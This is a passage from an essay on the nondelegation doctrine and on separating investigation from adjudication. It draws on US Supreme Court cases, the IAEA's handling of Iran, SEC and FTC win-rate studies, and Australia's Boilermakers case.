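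The boards' work closely resembles the 40 per cent increase that Denver's landowners faced more than a century later, which Holmes treated as a general measure requiring no individual hearings. The boards' work was coercive and domestic, and it affected a great many people, so it poses a problem for Gorsuch's view. He answered in 2025 that Congress had capped the total and fixed each state's share, so the boards could shift the burden among owners but not increase it. That difference matters if the worry is how much money the government takes, but it matters less to a farmer whose district the board has just revalued upwards. A defender of the doctrine might do better to say that the boards were estimating a fact, the market value of land, though "just and equitable" is an odd way to ask for an estimate.

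The dispute probably can't settle where judges should draw the line today. Even if Wurman is right that a limit existed, no one has found a founding-era definition of it, and Madison wrote in *The Federalist* that nobody could define the legislative province with certainty.

### The word "sufficient" in *Consumers' Research*

The 2025 case was about a charge that appears on most American telephone bills. In 1996 Congress required telecommunications companies to contribute to a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. It left the amount to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Every quarter the commission divides the expected cost of the subsidies by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own expected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the figure was 25.2 per cent, so a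 company that expected revenue of 100 million dollars had to pay 25.2 million, which it could recover from its customers. A non-profit group called Consumers' Research, together with a carrier and several consumers, asked the commission to set the figure at zero, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax.

The Supreme Court upheld the charge by six votes to three. The statute required the commission to collect contributions "sufficient" to support its programmes, and Consumers' Research read this as setting a minimum but no maximum. Kagan thought it set both a minimum and a maximum. She observed that if you asked a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 boxes of pizza arrived, you would not think he had followed your instructions. The commission therefore had to raise what the programmes needed and no more.

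That kind of ceiling has no effect unless the programmes have limits too. Kagan found those limits in the rest of the statute, which names the beneficiaries and lists criteria for the services they may receive. On her reading, a service must be affordable and essential to education, health or safety, and most residential customers must already subscribe to it. The statute calls this an "evolving" level of service, but she did not think that this freed the commission from the criteria. If Congress had promised everyone a landline, the programme would be obsolete by now, just as a computing-power threshold in an AI statute might be within a few years.

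Consumers' Research argued more ambitiously that a statute that raises revenue must contain a number, either a rate or a cap. Kagan rejected this for several reasons. The Court had already declined to create a special rule for taxes, in *Hampton* and again in 1989. Many agencies are funded by charges that Congress has not capped, including the Federal Reserve Board, which levies whatever it needs to cover its expenses from the regional Federal Reserve Banks. The lawyers had suggested that such charges might be fees rather than taxes, but she found the distinction unworkable, since bank deposit insurance, for example, benefits the banks that pay for it, their depositors and the wider public. Above all, she thought the rule would produce absurd results, because a law letting the commission collect up to five trillion dollars would satisfy it, but a law that set tight restrictions in words without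 giving a figure would not.

Gorsuch wrote the dissent, which Justice Clarence Thomas and Alito joined. He considered the contribution a tax, and said the Court had never before let an agency tax people at home unless Congress had set the rate. The rate had gone from under 4 per cent in 1998 to nearly 37 per cent in 2025 without any change in the statute, partly because the revenue it applies to, mostly from long-distance calls, has shrunk. Spending had also risen, from about 2.3 billion dollars to 8.6 billion, which Gorsuch called nearly double after inflation. Kagan replied that some of the programmes had barely started in 1998. Measured from 1999, the companies' payments had grown only from 7.4 billion to 8.4 billion in constant dollars.

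He also accused the majority of rewriting the law. The statute told the commission to "consider" whether a service was essential and widely used, and the commission had said for years that it must consider each criterion but need not find that each was met. Gorsuch seems to have the better case on the wording, since a person can consider a factor and then decide that others outweigh it. The commission has subsidised fast internet connections that most households did not yet have, and Gorsuch warned that such programmes might now be unlawful under Kagan's stricter reading. If so, the doctrine will have restrained the agency without invalidating anything, because the Court upheld the statute by giving it firmer limits. The Court also left open whether two other provisions, which allow "additional" and "advanced" services for schools, libraries and health care providers, contain enough guidance.

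Gorsuch partly agreed with Kagan about the five-trillion-dollar cap. He wrote that a bare instruction to collect fifty trillion dollars in income tax would guide nobody. But he saw some value in making Congress name a figure, because every member would then have to defend it to voters and would probably choose a smaller one. Kagan wanted a limit that would bind the commission, which words can provide as well as numbers. Gorsuch also wanted citizens to know whom to blame for the charge, and a number, even a badly chosen one, serves that purpose better than carefully drafted words.

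The commission had in turn handed some of the work to a private company, which estimates the programmes' costs and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. Consumers' Research complained that the commission approved the company's figures almost automatically. Kagan answered that how often an agency rejects advice makes no legal difference, as long as the advice has no effect until the agency adopts it. Frequent approval might mean that nobody was paying attention, that the two bodies had settled their differences informally beforehand, or that the commission's rules left little to estimate. She was right that the approval rate is ambiguous, but a commission that never read the figures would also pass her test.

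### Power that is hard to take back

The *Harvard Law Review*'s commentary predicted that challenges to President Trump's new tariffs might do better as arguments about what a statute means than as nondelegation claims. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) confirmed this. The President had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. In 2025 he declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on almost every country. Within days, he raised one of the duties on Chinese goods from 34 per cent to 84 and then to 125, bringing the total on most of them to 145 per cent.

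Six justices held that the act did not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the statute never mentions duties, and that the government could not name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses "duty" or a similar word and sets limits, such as 15 per cent for 150 days. Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, while Kagan and two others thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The majority did not have to decide whether Congress could have given the President this power explicitly.

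In a concurrence, Gorsuch argued that judges have always read grants of power this way. His examples include a 1786 English case about the Company of Cutlers, whose officials, like the factory inspector, both made and enforced rules. Parliament had given the company broad authority over its members. The company adopted a by-law that let its officials search workshops for shoddy goods, and they seized a man's forks. Lord Mansfield held the seizure unlawful because confiscation was an extraordinary power that Parliament had not expressly conferred.

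Gorsuch then pointed out that, unlike with the cutlers, Congress may be unable to take back a power it has given the President. A private employer can withdraw the authority of an agent who goes too far. Congress can withdraw the President's only by passing a statute, which he would probably veto because no President is likely to surrender a power he enjoys using, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If a court mistakenly reads an old statute as granting a power, the mistake may therefore be almost impossible to correct, whereas if it reads the statute too narrowly, Congress can still grant the power later. Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, finds this compelling and stresses that the President both receives the power and takes part in any decision to take it back. The point does not depend on who is in office, since Vik Amar had published a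 version of it in 1996, under a Democratic President.

Congress's emergency legislation originally let the two houses end an emergency by a joint vote that the President could not veto. After *Chadha* struck down the legislative veto, Congress amended the law to require a resolution that either the President signs or Congress passes over his veto.

The retrieval problem also weakens Posner and Vermeule's position, which is easiest to defend if Congress can take back the powers it delegates. The problem does not arise for the inspector, who has no say in whether the legislature changes her powers. When a delegate can obstruct a repeal, the simplest precaution is to give the grant an expiry date. Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker recommended in *Delegation and Time* (2020) that Congress make more use of temporary grants. When a grant expires, the delegate has to persuade the legislature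 to renew it and cannot use a veto to keep the power.

The case also showed that even judges who want to protect legislative powers disagree about which powers those are. Thomas had joined Gorsuch's dissent about the telephone charge, but in the tariff case he dissented, arguing that Congress may hand over most of its powers, including its tariff power, without limit. Gorsuch himself had suggested in 2025 that tariffs might differ from domestic taxes. Clarke (2026), in *Clarke on Justice Gorsuch’s Learning Resources Concurrence*, was therefore surprised that Gorsuch now placed the tariff power in Congress alone.

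### State courts, *Meroni* and the German rule

Whether stricter wording would make judges behave differently is partly a factual question, and the American states offer some evidence. Their courts apply their own constitutions, using tests that range from loose ones like Taft's to demanding ones closer to Gorsuch's. Daniel Walters compared them in *Decoding Nondelegation After Gundy* (2022) and found that the wording of the test did little to explain how often courts struck statutes down. Michigan's courts, for example, had long asked only for standards as precise as the subject allowed. In October 2020 the state's Supreme Court used that forgiving test to invalidate a 1945 statute under which the governor had issued emergency orders during the pandemic. Four of the seven judges thought that "reasonable" and "necessary" gave too little guidance for powers that were so broad and had no end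 date.

Walters's comparison may understate the effect of a strict test, because legislators who expect strict judges may write more careful statutes, leaving less to strike down. His finding is still a reason to doubt that a new formula would change how judges rule by itself. The Michigan judges cared about the breadth and duration of the power, and they did not need a stricter formula to take these into account.

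The European Union has a rule that looks stricter. It comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), a case about the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Union. The Community's executive, the High Authority, had let private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers to even out the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can review against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy. The scheme closely resembled the American telephone fund, since a private body calculated a compulsory charge, but the court demanded more supervision. The High Authority could refuse to approve certain decisions of the Brussels bodies, but the judges did not think this gave it enough control.

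Later judges have applied *Meroni* less strictly. In 2014 the same court let the Union's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when markets were under threat. The regulator had to choose when to act, but the legislation listed the conditions and required it to consult other authorities first.

Germany's constitution requires a statute that authorises regulations to specify their content, purpose and extent. The Federal Constitutional Court has added that parliament must settle *essential* matters itself, and it judges what is essential largely by how far a measure affects basic rights. This gives judges more guidance than Marshall's "important subjects". Parliament can still leave technical questions to others. In 1978 the court upheld a nuclear licensing law that required precautions in line with the current state of science and technology and left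 officials to determine what that was. Parliament had made the essential decision, which was to allow nuclear power.

A government can still lose a case under the rule. In 2003 the court heard the case of Fereshta Ludin, whom the state of Baden-Württemberg had refused to employ as a teacher because she intended to wear a headscarf in class. The judges held that school officials could not impose such a ban on their own, because it restricted religious freedom and no state statute provided for it specifically enough. The state parliament banned teachers' headscarves by statute the following year.

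## Separating monitoring and investigation from judgment

Even if a parliament settles every essential matter about machine guards, someone still has to find out whether factories have them. The investigators will form opinions about particular owners, usually before the owners have had a chance to reply. This is a further reason to let a different body decide the cases. Whoever designs the institutions then has to specify where investigation ends and make sure that the deciding body does more than repeat what the investigators tell it.

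### Which branch investigates

In 1924 a Senate committee was investigating why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted the people behind Teapot Dome, a scandal over bribes for leases on naval oil reserves. It summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. He stayed away, and a Senate officer arrested him. The Constitution does not mention any such power, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) upheld it because a legislature needs information to legislate well. Justia's *Congressional Investigations* quotes the justices calling the power an "essential and appropriate auxiliary to the legislative function". It also notes that the House had already used the power in 1792 to investigate a general's defeat.

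An auxiliary power should extend only as far as the work it assists. In the reference entry *McGrain v. Daugherty*, Shapiro describes an 1881 ruling that Congress may look into private affairs only to gather information for new laws. He thinks the Senate in *McGrain* was really trying to expose wrongdoing. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the inquiry because Congress could have legislated about the Justice Department, a condition almost any committee can meet. Two years later, in another Teapot Dome case, the Court confirmed that a witness may at least refuse to answer questions not pertinent to the inquiry.

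In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished an agency's power to investigate from a court's. The FTC had ordered several salt producers to stop certain trade practices, and a court of appeals had commanded them to obey. When the commission later demanded extra reports on whether they were complying, the companies argued that checking compliance with a court's decree was the court's job. Justice Jackson rejected this argument. He reasoned that a court can usually call for evidence only once it has a case before it, while an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to be sure that nobody is breaking the law. He compared the agency's power to a grand jury's. But a grand jury belongs to the courts, and in a 1919 opinion the Supreme Court had called the grand jury's inquisitorial function an incident of the judicial power.

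In France, a judge called the *juge d'instruction*, or investigating judge, handles the investigation of the most serious crimes. This judge questions suspects, orders searches and must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. French law bars the same judge from sitting at the trial, so even a system that treats investigation as judicial work separates it from the verdict. Since 2001 a second judge has decided whether to detain a suspect before trial. This safeguard soon failed in Outreau, in northern France, where an investigating judge believed accusations of child abuse against many innocent people. The judges who approved their detention relied heavily on the investigator's file. Courts eventually acquitted thirteen of the accused, most of whom had spent long periods in prison.

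Taiwan's constitution gives the oversight of officials to a separate branch, the Control Yuan. Sun Yat-sen, who devised the constitution's five-branch scheme, took the idea for this branch from the censors of imperial China, who watched other officials for the emperor. The Control Yuan investigates public servants and agencies, audits government spending and can impeach officials, but a court decides on any penalty. In 2004 Taiwan's constitutional court held that the legislature also has a power to investigate, as an aid to its own functions, which is close to the reasoning in *McGrain*. Being a separate branch has given the Control Yuan little security. From 2005 to 2008 it had no members because the legislature would not act on the president's nominations.

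The division into legislative, executive and judicial functions sorts acts by their effect on the law or on people's rights. Gathering information may burden a witness, but it doesn't decide what the law is or what rights anyone has, so lawyers tend to classify it by its purpose. They treat an inquiry as legislative if it might lead to a bill and as judicial if it might lead to a trial. The division therefore gives someone designing institutions no reason to place monitoring in one branch rather than another. They have to look instead to the purposes of separating powers, and the most relevant is Locke's concern to keep people from judging their own case.

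### Iran before the nuclear inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Its procedure divides an enforcer's work more fully than most national agencies do. Under its Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying and report any breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the matter to the United Nations Security Council. The Board can withdraw the agency's own assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

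The IAEA's Statute has inspectors "determine" compliance and the Board "find" non-compliance, and both verbs could describe judging. The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), illustrates both steps. It first recites the Director General's conclusions, including that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three named places. The Board then makes the legal finding itself, that Iran's many failures to cooperate since 2019 constitute non-compliance. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and eleven states abstained.

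The Board put off its report to the Security Council. The next day Israel attacked Iran, and the United States later joined in bombing nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, then later let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Board passed another resolution in November 2025 urging Iran to cooperate, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement with the agency on how inspections would resume. A second war began in February 2026. In June the Board recalled its finding from the year before in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), but still did not refer the case to the Security Council.

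The IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Sanctions were unlikely to follow because Russia and China have vetoes, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a joint objection by Iran, Russia and China that the Board risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that older UN sanctions had come back into force in 2025, but China and Russia blocked the work of the committee that oversees them by refusing to recognise it. When the Security Council met on 27 October, the IAEA's Director General again asked Iran for access. Al-Monitor's *UN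 nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic.

Different bodies carried out the three tasks throughout. Inspectors did not have to decide whether a breach justified a diplomatic crisis, and the Board could wait nearly fifteen months before reporting a breach that it "shall" report under the Statute. The separation was especially useful because the main charge was failure to cooperate with the inspectors. They were in effect the complainants, so someone else had to decide whether their complaint was justified.

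The Board was independent of the inspectors, but not of the parties to the conflict. The United States was at war with Iran when it proposed the referral with Britain, France and Germany, and Iran's allies voted against it. The joint objection therefore has some force, although leaving the matter to technicians would have made the inspectors judges of the complaint. The separation also did not protect the inspectors from the consequences of the Board's judgment. Iran responded to the resolution by restricting inspections, because access was what it could most easily withhold.

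### Whether naming the perpetrator is fact-finding

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces a treaty banning such weapons, had to decide in 2018 whether its investigators could identify who had used them. Since 2014 its fact-finding mission in Syria had been allowed to establish only whether someone had used a chemical weapon. A separate team, which the Security Council had set up jointly with the OPCW, named those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others, but its mandate ended in late 2017 after Russia vetoed the renewal.

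Britain then proposed that the OPCW's own staff should identify the perpetrators in Syria. Supporters of the proposal pointed out that the treaty already required inspectors to report any information that might help identify the origin of a weapon. Russia and others replied that assigning blame was the Security Council's job and that the OPCW could not take it on unless the treaty was amended. In June 2018 the member states approved the proposal by 82 votes to 24.

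Britain had the better argument about what kind of question this was. Who dropped a canister is as much a matter of fact as what was in it, and the same fragments and flight records may help answer both questions. But Russia was right that investigators who identified the attacker would be doing much of a judge's work. The treaty forbids its members to use chemical weapons under any circumstances, so once investigators have found that a state's air force used one, there is hardly any legal question left about whether that state broke the treaty.

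The OPCW tried to preserve the distinction between investigation and judgment in its new team's reports. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one town in March 2017. It added that it was not a judicial body and had no authority to make final findings of non-compliance. A year later, the member states acted on the report by suspending Syria's right to vote. The decision remained theirs because they could have rejected the team's evidence, but they did not have to interpret anything.

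How much a monitor decides depends partly on the rule. When the law sets a minimum height for a safety guard, an inspector who reports that the guard is too low has nearly decided the case against the owner, but when the law requires only reasonable safety, she can describe the guard in full detail and still leave the judgment to someone else. A legislature that writes precise rules to limit an agency's discretion therefore also gives more influence to whoever gathers the facts. Under such rules, a separate judge is useful mainly for checking the inspector's measurements, which requires access to her evidence as well as her conclusion.

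### Walls inside an agency

Section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act lets the same agency investigate and judge a case but restricts what individual employees may do. It applies only to the Act's formal, trial-like cases.

In an FTC case against a company accused of deceiving customers, section 554(d) requires the administrative law judge who hears the evidence to write the initial or recommended decision, unless he becomes unavailable. The judge may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. He also may not work under the supervision of anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency. The staff who built the case may not help decide it or any factually related case, either at the hearing or on review by the commissioners, though they may appear openly as witnesses or lawyers.

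The restriction applies case by case, so a lawyer who prosecuted one company may advise the commissioners on an unrelated case the next month, and will presumably still think like a prosecutor. The section also exempts applications for initial licences and disputes about the rates and practices of public utilities, where Congress evidently expected expert advice to matter more than accusations.

The largest exemption covers the heads of the agency, which is why the FTC's commissioners can both approve a complaint and decide the appeal. Without it, Congress would have had to set up another body to hear appeals or leave the final decision to the administrative law judge. Balto (2013), a former FTC lawyer, writes that the commissioners work closely with the staff in developing a case and directing the investigation. In a speech about holding both roles, Commissioner Rosch recalled that when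 he joined in 2006, he did not think the agency's litigation was aggressive enough. That is a reasonable concern for a head prosecutor, but it is awkward when he also judges the agency's cases.

The exemption also weakens the protection at lower levels of the agency. Grundfest (2016) notes in *Fair or Foul* that the SEC's commission reviews its judges' decisions afresh and can reverse the result or raise or lower the penalty. The officials who authorised the accusation can therefore reconsider everything decided at the hearing, however carefully the agency insulates it.

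The separation between investigation and judgment within an agency can fail for mundane reasons. In 2022 the SEC disclosed that support staff in its enforcement division had been able to open confidential memos in which other lawyers advised the commissioners on how to decide cases. This seems to have been unintended, and happened because the agency had not set up its databases to keep the two groups apart. The SEC reported no sign that the access had affected any decision, but in 2023 it dismissed 42 pending cases.

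### *Withrow* and *Williams*

In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court considered whether the same body can fairly investigate and judge a case. Duane Larkin, a doctor, performed abortions at a clinic in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical board, whose members were practising physicians, held a closed hearing to investigate him. His lawyer could attend but could not cross-examine witnesses. The board then charged Larkin with, among other things, practising under a false name and sharing fees illegally, and proposed a second hearing, before the same members, on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court blocked the second hearing, ruling that the board could not impartially judge charges it had investigated.

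The justices unanimously reversed this. Justice White wrote that adjudicators enjoy "a presumption of honesty and integrity", and that Larkin had to show a real risk of bias in his case. The board also had a different question to decide at each hearing, since grounds for a charge are not proof of it. White compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later presides at the trial, which nobody considers improper.

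The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a judge who issues a warrant reads evidence that the police have collected and has no stake in whether they collected it well, whereas the board had decided whom to call and what to ask. Twenty years earlier, in *In re Murchison*, the Court had reviewed the conduct of a Michigan judge who, sitting as a one-man grand jury, questioned two police officers in secret, accused them of contempt, and then tried and convicted them himself. The Court held this unfair, partly because the judge was likely to rely on his own memory of the secret session, which nobody could cross-examine. White distinguished the case, but the doctors on the board could also remember what they had heard at the first hearing.

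*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) applied a much stricter standard to a judge. In 1986 Ronald Castille, then Philadelphia's district attorney, approved his staff's request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams for murder. By 2014 Castille was chief justice of Pennsylvania. A lower court had set aside the death sentence after finding that the trial prosecutor had hidden evidence, and Castille refused to recuse himself from the state's appeal. He and his colleagues unanimously reinstated the sentence.

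Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the eight justices, held that a judge may not hear a case after "significant, personal involvement" as a prosecutor in a critical decision about it. Kennedy thought such a judge might be too attached to the earlier decision to see it afresh. It did not matter that almost thirty years had passed, that Castille had only approved a memo, or that the outcome would have been the same without his vote.

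An FTC commissioner who votes to issue a complaint and votes on the appeal two years later has at least as much reason as Castille had to defend the earlier decision. Castille's case was about a man's life, whereas the FTC mostly orders companies to change their conduct. Another judge could also have easily taken Castille's place, but disqualifying every commissioner who had approved a complaint might leave nobody to decide it. The difficulty of replacing commissioners explains why Congress might tolerate the arrangement, but not why a commissioner's mind would work differently from a judge's. If Kennedy was right about the psychology, the Court in *Withrow* presumed away a risk that it treated as serious in *Williams*.

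### Win rates before the SEC's judges

It seems possible to test whether agencies favour themselves by counting how often they win. In May 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that since October 2010 the SEC had won about 90 per cent of contested cases before its own administrative law judges and 69 per cent in federal court. Congress had recently let the agency seek fines from almost anyone in either forum, so critics suspected it of taking weak cases to friendly judges. A retired SEC judge also alleged pressure to favour the agency. According to the law firm Burr, the SEC's inspector general investigated and in January 2016 reported no evidence of bias. The newspaper later put the SEC's win rates at 86 per cent before its own judges and 70 per cent in federal court, according to a summary by ABI, a bankruptcy lawyers' group.

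Velikonja (2017), in *Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?*, checked the claim against every enforcement action the SEC filed in fiscal years 2007 to 2015. She excluded routine follow-up proceedings, which the agency almost always wins and always files in-house, and people whom the SEC sued only to recover money that others had obtained illegally. That left 8,021 defendants. Most settled, and only 283 took their cases to a trial or an in-house hearing.

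The table shows how much the SEC's success depends on what one counts. A win means that the SEC proved at least one charge.

| Cases counted | SEC wins in court | SEC wins before its own judges |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and full hearings only | 105 of 127 (83%) | 139 of 156 (89%) |
| As the newspaper apparently counted | 105 of 156 (67%) | 146 of 163 (90%) |
| All cases that a judge or jury decided | 449 of 513 (87.5%) | 146 of 163 (89.6%) |
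| The same, plus cases the SEC dropped as apparently unwinnable | 449 of 560 (80%) | 146 of 164 (89%) |

Velikonja could reproduce the newspaper's figures only by counting court cases that judges had dismissed over the SEC's objection and leaving out *summary judgments*, which judges issue without a trial when the important facts are not in real dispute. The SEC won 344 of the 357 cases decided that way. Including them narrows the gap to two percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Some of these wins may have been easy because 80 of the defendants had already been convicted of a crime or pleaded guilty over the same conduct, but excluding those defendants lowers the court figure only to 85 per cent.

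The last row shows a statistically significant difference. The SEC dropped 47 court cases and only one in-house case, either apparently because they were weak or for no stated reason. Court procedure may expose weak cases better because it allows more time and more questioning of witnesses beforehand. The difference could also reflect the kinds of cases involved, since the SEC most often dropped insider-trading charges and seldom took those to its own judges. When Velikonja used regressions to hold such features constant, the effect of the forum mostly disappeared. Velikonja later reported in *What is Lucia About?* that the effect was significant in 3 of 33 versions, where chance alone might produce one or two. In *Amicus Brief of David Zaring* (2018), Zaring likewise told the Supreme Court that defendants had not done better in court than in-house.

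These figures refute the newspaper's comparison, but they don't show that the SEC's judges are unbiased, and Velikonja warns against reading them as if they did. They also predate *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which entitles defendants to a jury when the agency seeks penalties for fraud.

### How case selection distorts win rates

The agency chooses which cases to bring and where, so the two forums do not hear comparable cases. Suppose the factory inspector can take disputes either to her own hearing officer or to a court, and both are equally fair. She has 100 simple cases about missing machine guards and 100 difficult ones about the causes of an injury. In either forum, she would win 95 per cent of the simple cases and 60 per cent of the difficult ones. If she takes 80 simple and 20 difficult cases to the hearing officer and the rest to court, she will win 88 per cent before the officer and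 67 per cent in court. Her choice of cases alone produces a gap about as wide as the newspaper's.

Selection can hide bias just as easily. Suppose the officer favours her so much in difficult cases that she wins 80 per cent of them. She notices and takes 80 of the difficult cases and 20 simple ones to him. She now wins 83 per cent of her cases before the biased officer and 88 per cent in court, where most of the simple cases have gone.

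Defendants also influence which cases reach a hearing. An owner who expects to lose before the hearing officer may accept a larger fine to avoid the hearing. The officer's bias would then increase the fines in settlements, while the only owners who still fought would be those with unusually good cases, which would lower the inspector's win rate. Since about three quarters of the SEC's defendants settled, counts of contested cases leave out most of the cases in which bias could do harm.

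Following one case through successive decisions avoids part of this problem because the facts stay the same. Velikonja found 56 appeals from the SEC's judges to the commissioners, who had authorised the charges. The commissioners left 29 decisions unchanged, reduced the penalties in 17 and increased them in 10. In four of those 10, they penalised people whom the judge had cleared. Commissioners who simply backed their staff would not have reduced penalties so often. However, losing defendants have the most reason to appeal, so the commissioners had many more opportunities to reduce a penalty than to overturn an acquittal.

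### Counting the FTC's decisions

The counts for the FTC differ even more sharply. In 2015 Joshua Wright, then a commissioner, said that over nearly twenty years the commission had upheld every decision in which an administrative law judge found a violation and reversed every one in which the judge found none. His fellow commissioner Ohlhausen, in *Administrative Litigation at the FTC*, called her own study the most comprehensive to date. A 2016 MLex headline reports her conclusion: *Ohlhausen says study shows FTC's in-house court isn't pre-ordained to find liability*.

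The number of staff wins depends on how one counts mixed results. In 2014 the commission upheld one charge against McWane, a maker of iron pipe fittings, and dismissed the others. Wright's measure counts this as a win for the staff, even though McWane defeated most of the complaint. The number also depends on the period studied, because new commissioners can be more or less willing to dismiss cases their predecessors brought.

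The first half of Wright's count, the cases in which an independent judge had already agreed with the staff, is weak evidence of bias, since commissioners who screen cases properly should bring few bad ones. The second half is stronger evidence, because the judge who heard the witnesses had found the staff's case inadequate. Even so, a commission that wants to develop the law may bring cases that existing precedents do not support, expecting its own judge to follow the precedents and intending to change them on appeal.

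Federal appeals courts have had mixed views of these reversals. The in-house judge had cleared Schering-Plough, a drug company; Rambus, a designer of memory chips; and Realcomp, a property-listing service. The commission ruled against all three, and the courts set aside its decisions against Schering-Plough and Rambus but upheld the one against Realcomp.

In *Rambus*, the commission issued its complaint in 2002 and ruled against the company in 2006. Every seat changed hands in between, so none of the commissioners who overruled the judge had voted for the complaint. Attachment to their own earlier votes, the kind of bias *Williams* was meant to prevent, therefore cannot explain the result. If the commissioners leaned towards the staff, it was because they ran the same agency and shared its aims, and replacing one commissioner with another would not have removed that bias.

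## Splitting tasks between bodies and choosing who interprets the rules

A legislature that wants to remove a bias that comes from working for the same agency has to give the cases to people outside that agency. Australia did this in 1956, after its highest court broke up a tribunal that had both set wages and punished strikers. The United States did it in 1970, when Congress set up a national system of workplace safety and gave contested cases to a separate agency. Neither case isolates the effect of this separation, because much else about labour relations changed over the same years, but both arrangements have lasted long enough for their drawbacks to appear.

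### The Boilermakers' case

From 1904 Australia had a Court of Conciliation and Arbitration, which settled industrial disputes that crossed state borders. Its settlements, called *awards*, set wages and conditions and bound the employers and unions in the dispute. The court could also punish breaches. The Parliamentary Education Office's *The Boilermakers Case* describes a strike that defied an award banning any industrial action. The Arbitration Court found the ironworkers' union and the Boilermakers' Society in contempt and fined both. The Boilermakers then asked the High Court whether one body could both make awards and punish breaches of them.

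In the High Court of Australia's *The Queen against Kirby and Others; Ex parte Boilermakers' Society of Australia* (1956), four of the seven judges held that the Arbitration Court could not both make awards and enforce them. They relied on a distinction much like the one Holmes drew in *Prentis*. An arbitrator decides what the parties' rights will be from now on, while a judge decides what their rights already are, so making an award is not judicial work but fining a union for breaching it is. The majority treated the constitution's chapter on the judiciary as complete, so Australia's federal courts may do little besides judging. Because the Arbitration Court was mainly an arbitrator, it had to give up its judicial powers. The legal scholar Fiona Wheeler notes that it lost them even though its judges had life tenure, and that they included interpreting awards as well as enforcing them.

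The majority cared about judicial independence, because in a federation the courts have to tell governments when they have exceeded their powers. But they based the split on classifying the two kinds of work, so they did not need evidence that combining them had done harm or that the Arbitration Court had treated the Boilermakers unfairly. The case went on to the Privy Council in London, which upheld the majority in 1957. Viscount Simonds remarked in his judgment that the Australian judges had been unable to agree.

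Parliament replaced the old court with two bodies. According to Australian Trade Union Archives' *Commonwealth Conciliation & Arbitration Commission*, a new commission took over conciliation and arbitration, while a Commonwealth Industrial Court received the judicial power. Richard Kirby, the chief judge named in the case, became the commission's first president.

Employers could now get a strike ban from the commission and ask the court to impose fines for breaching it. The court could not change the award, and the commission, which knew the dispute, had no say over the fines. In 1969 an Industrial Court judge jailed Clarrie O'Shea, a tramway union official who had refused to cooperate with the collection of his union's unpaid fines, and hundreds of thousands of workers stopped work in protest. The next year Parliament reconnected the two tasks, while keeping them in separate bodies, by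 requiring employers to take such disputes back to the commission before asking the court to enforce a ban.

Judges have disagreed about whether the split was worthwhile. Chief Justice Garfield Barwick wrote in 1974 that it had been unnecessary for protecting the courts and had produced "excessive subtlety and technicality" without a compensating benefit. In 1996, most of the High Court stopped a federal judge from preparing a report for a minister, and defended the separation of judicial work as a safeguard of liberty and of judges' independence. Barwick was concerned with how well the government functions, while the 1996 majority was concerned with whether people can trust the courts when a government is a party. The history of the Industrial Court gives Barwick some support, since it is hard to find a union that was treated more mildly because of the split, but it does not settle the disagreement.

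The decision settled that a court decides what an award means. If the commission dislikes the court's interpretation, it can amend the award for the future. The High Court confirmed in 1987 that the commission may still form its own view of the parties' existing rights when making a new award, but that view does not bind the parties. The Fair Work Commission and the federal courts divide the work in broadly the same way today.

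### From citation to review in American workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 put the Secretary of Labor, acting through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in charge of writing safety standards, inspecting workplaces and prosecuting breaches. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), a three-member body independent of the Labor Department, decides contested cases. Lawyers call this arrangement *split enforcement*. The Act did not settle who interprets the rules.

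The House of Representatives' bill would have divided the work further, with an independent board writing the standards, the Secretary only enforcing them, and the commission judging cases. The Senate dropped the board. Its committee thought an official who both wrote the rules and saw how they worked in practice would run a "sounder program", and that Congress would know whom to hold accountable for it.

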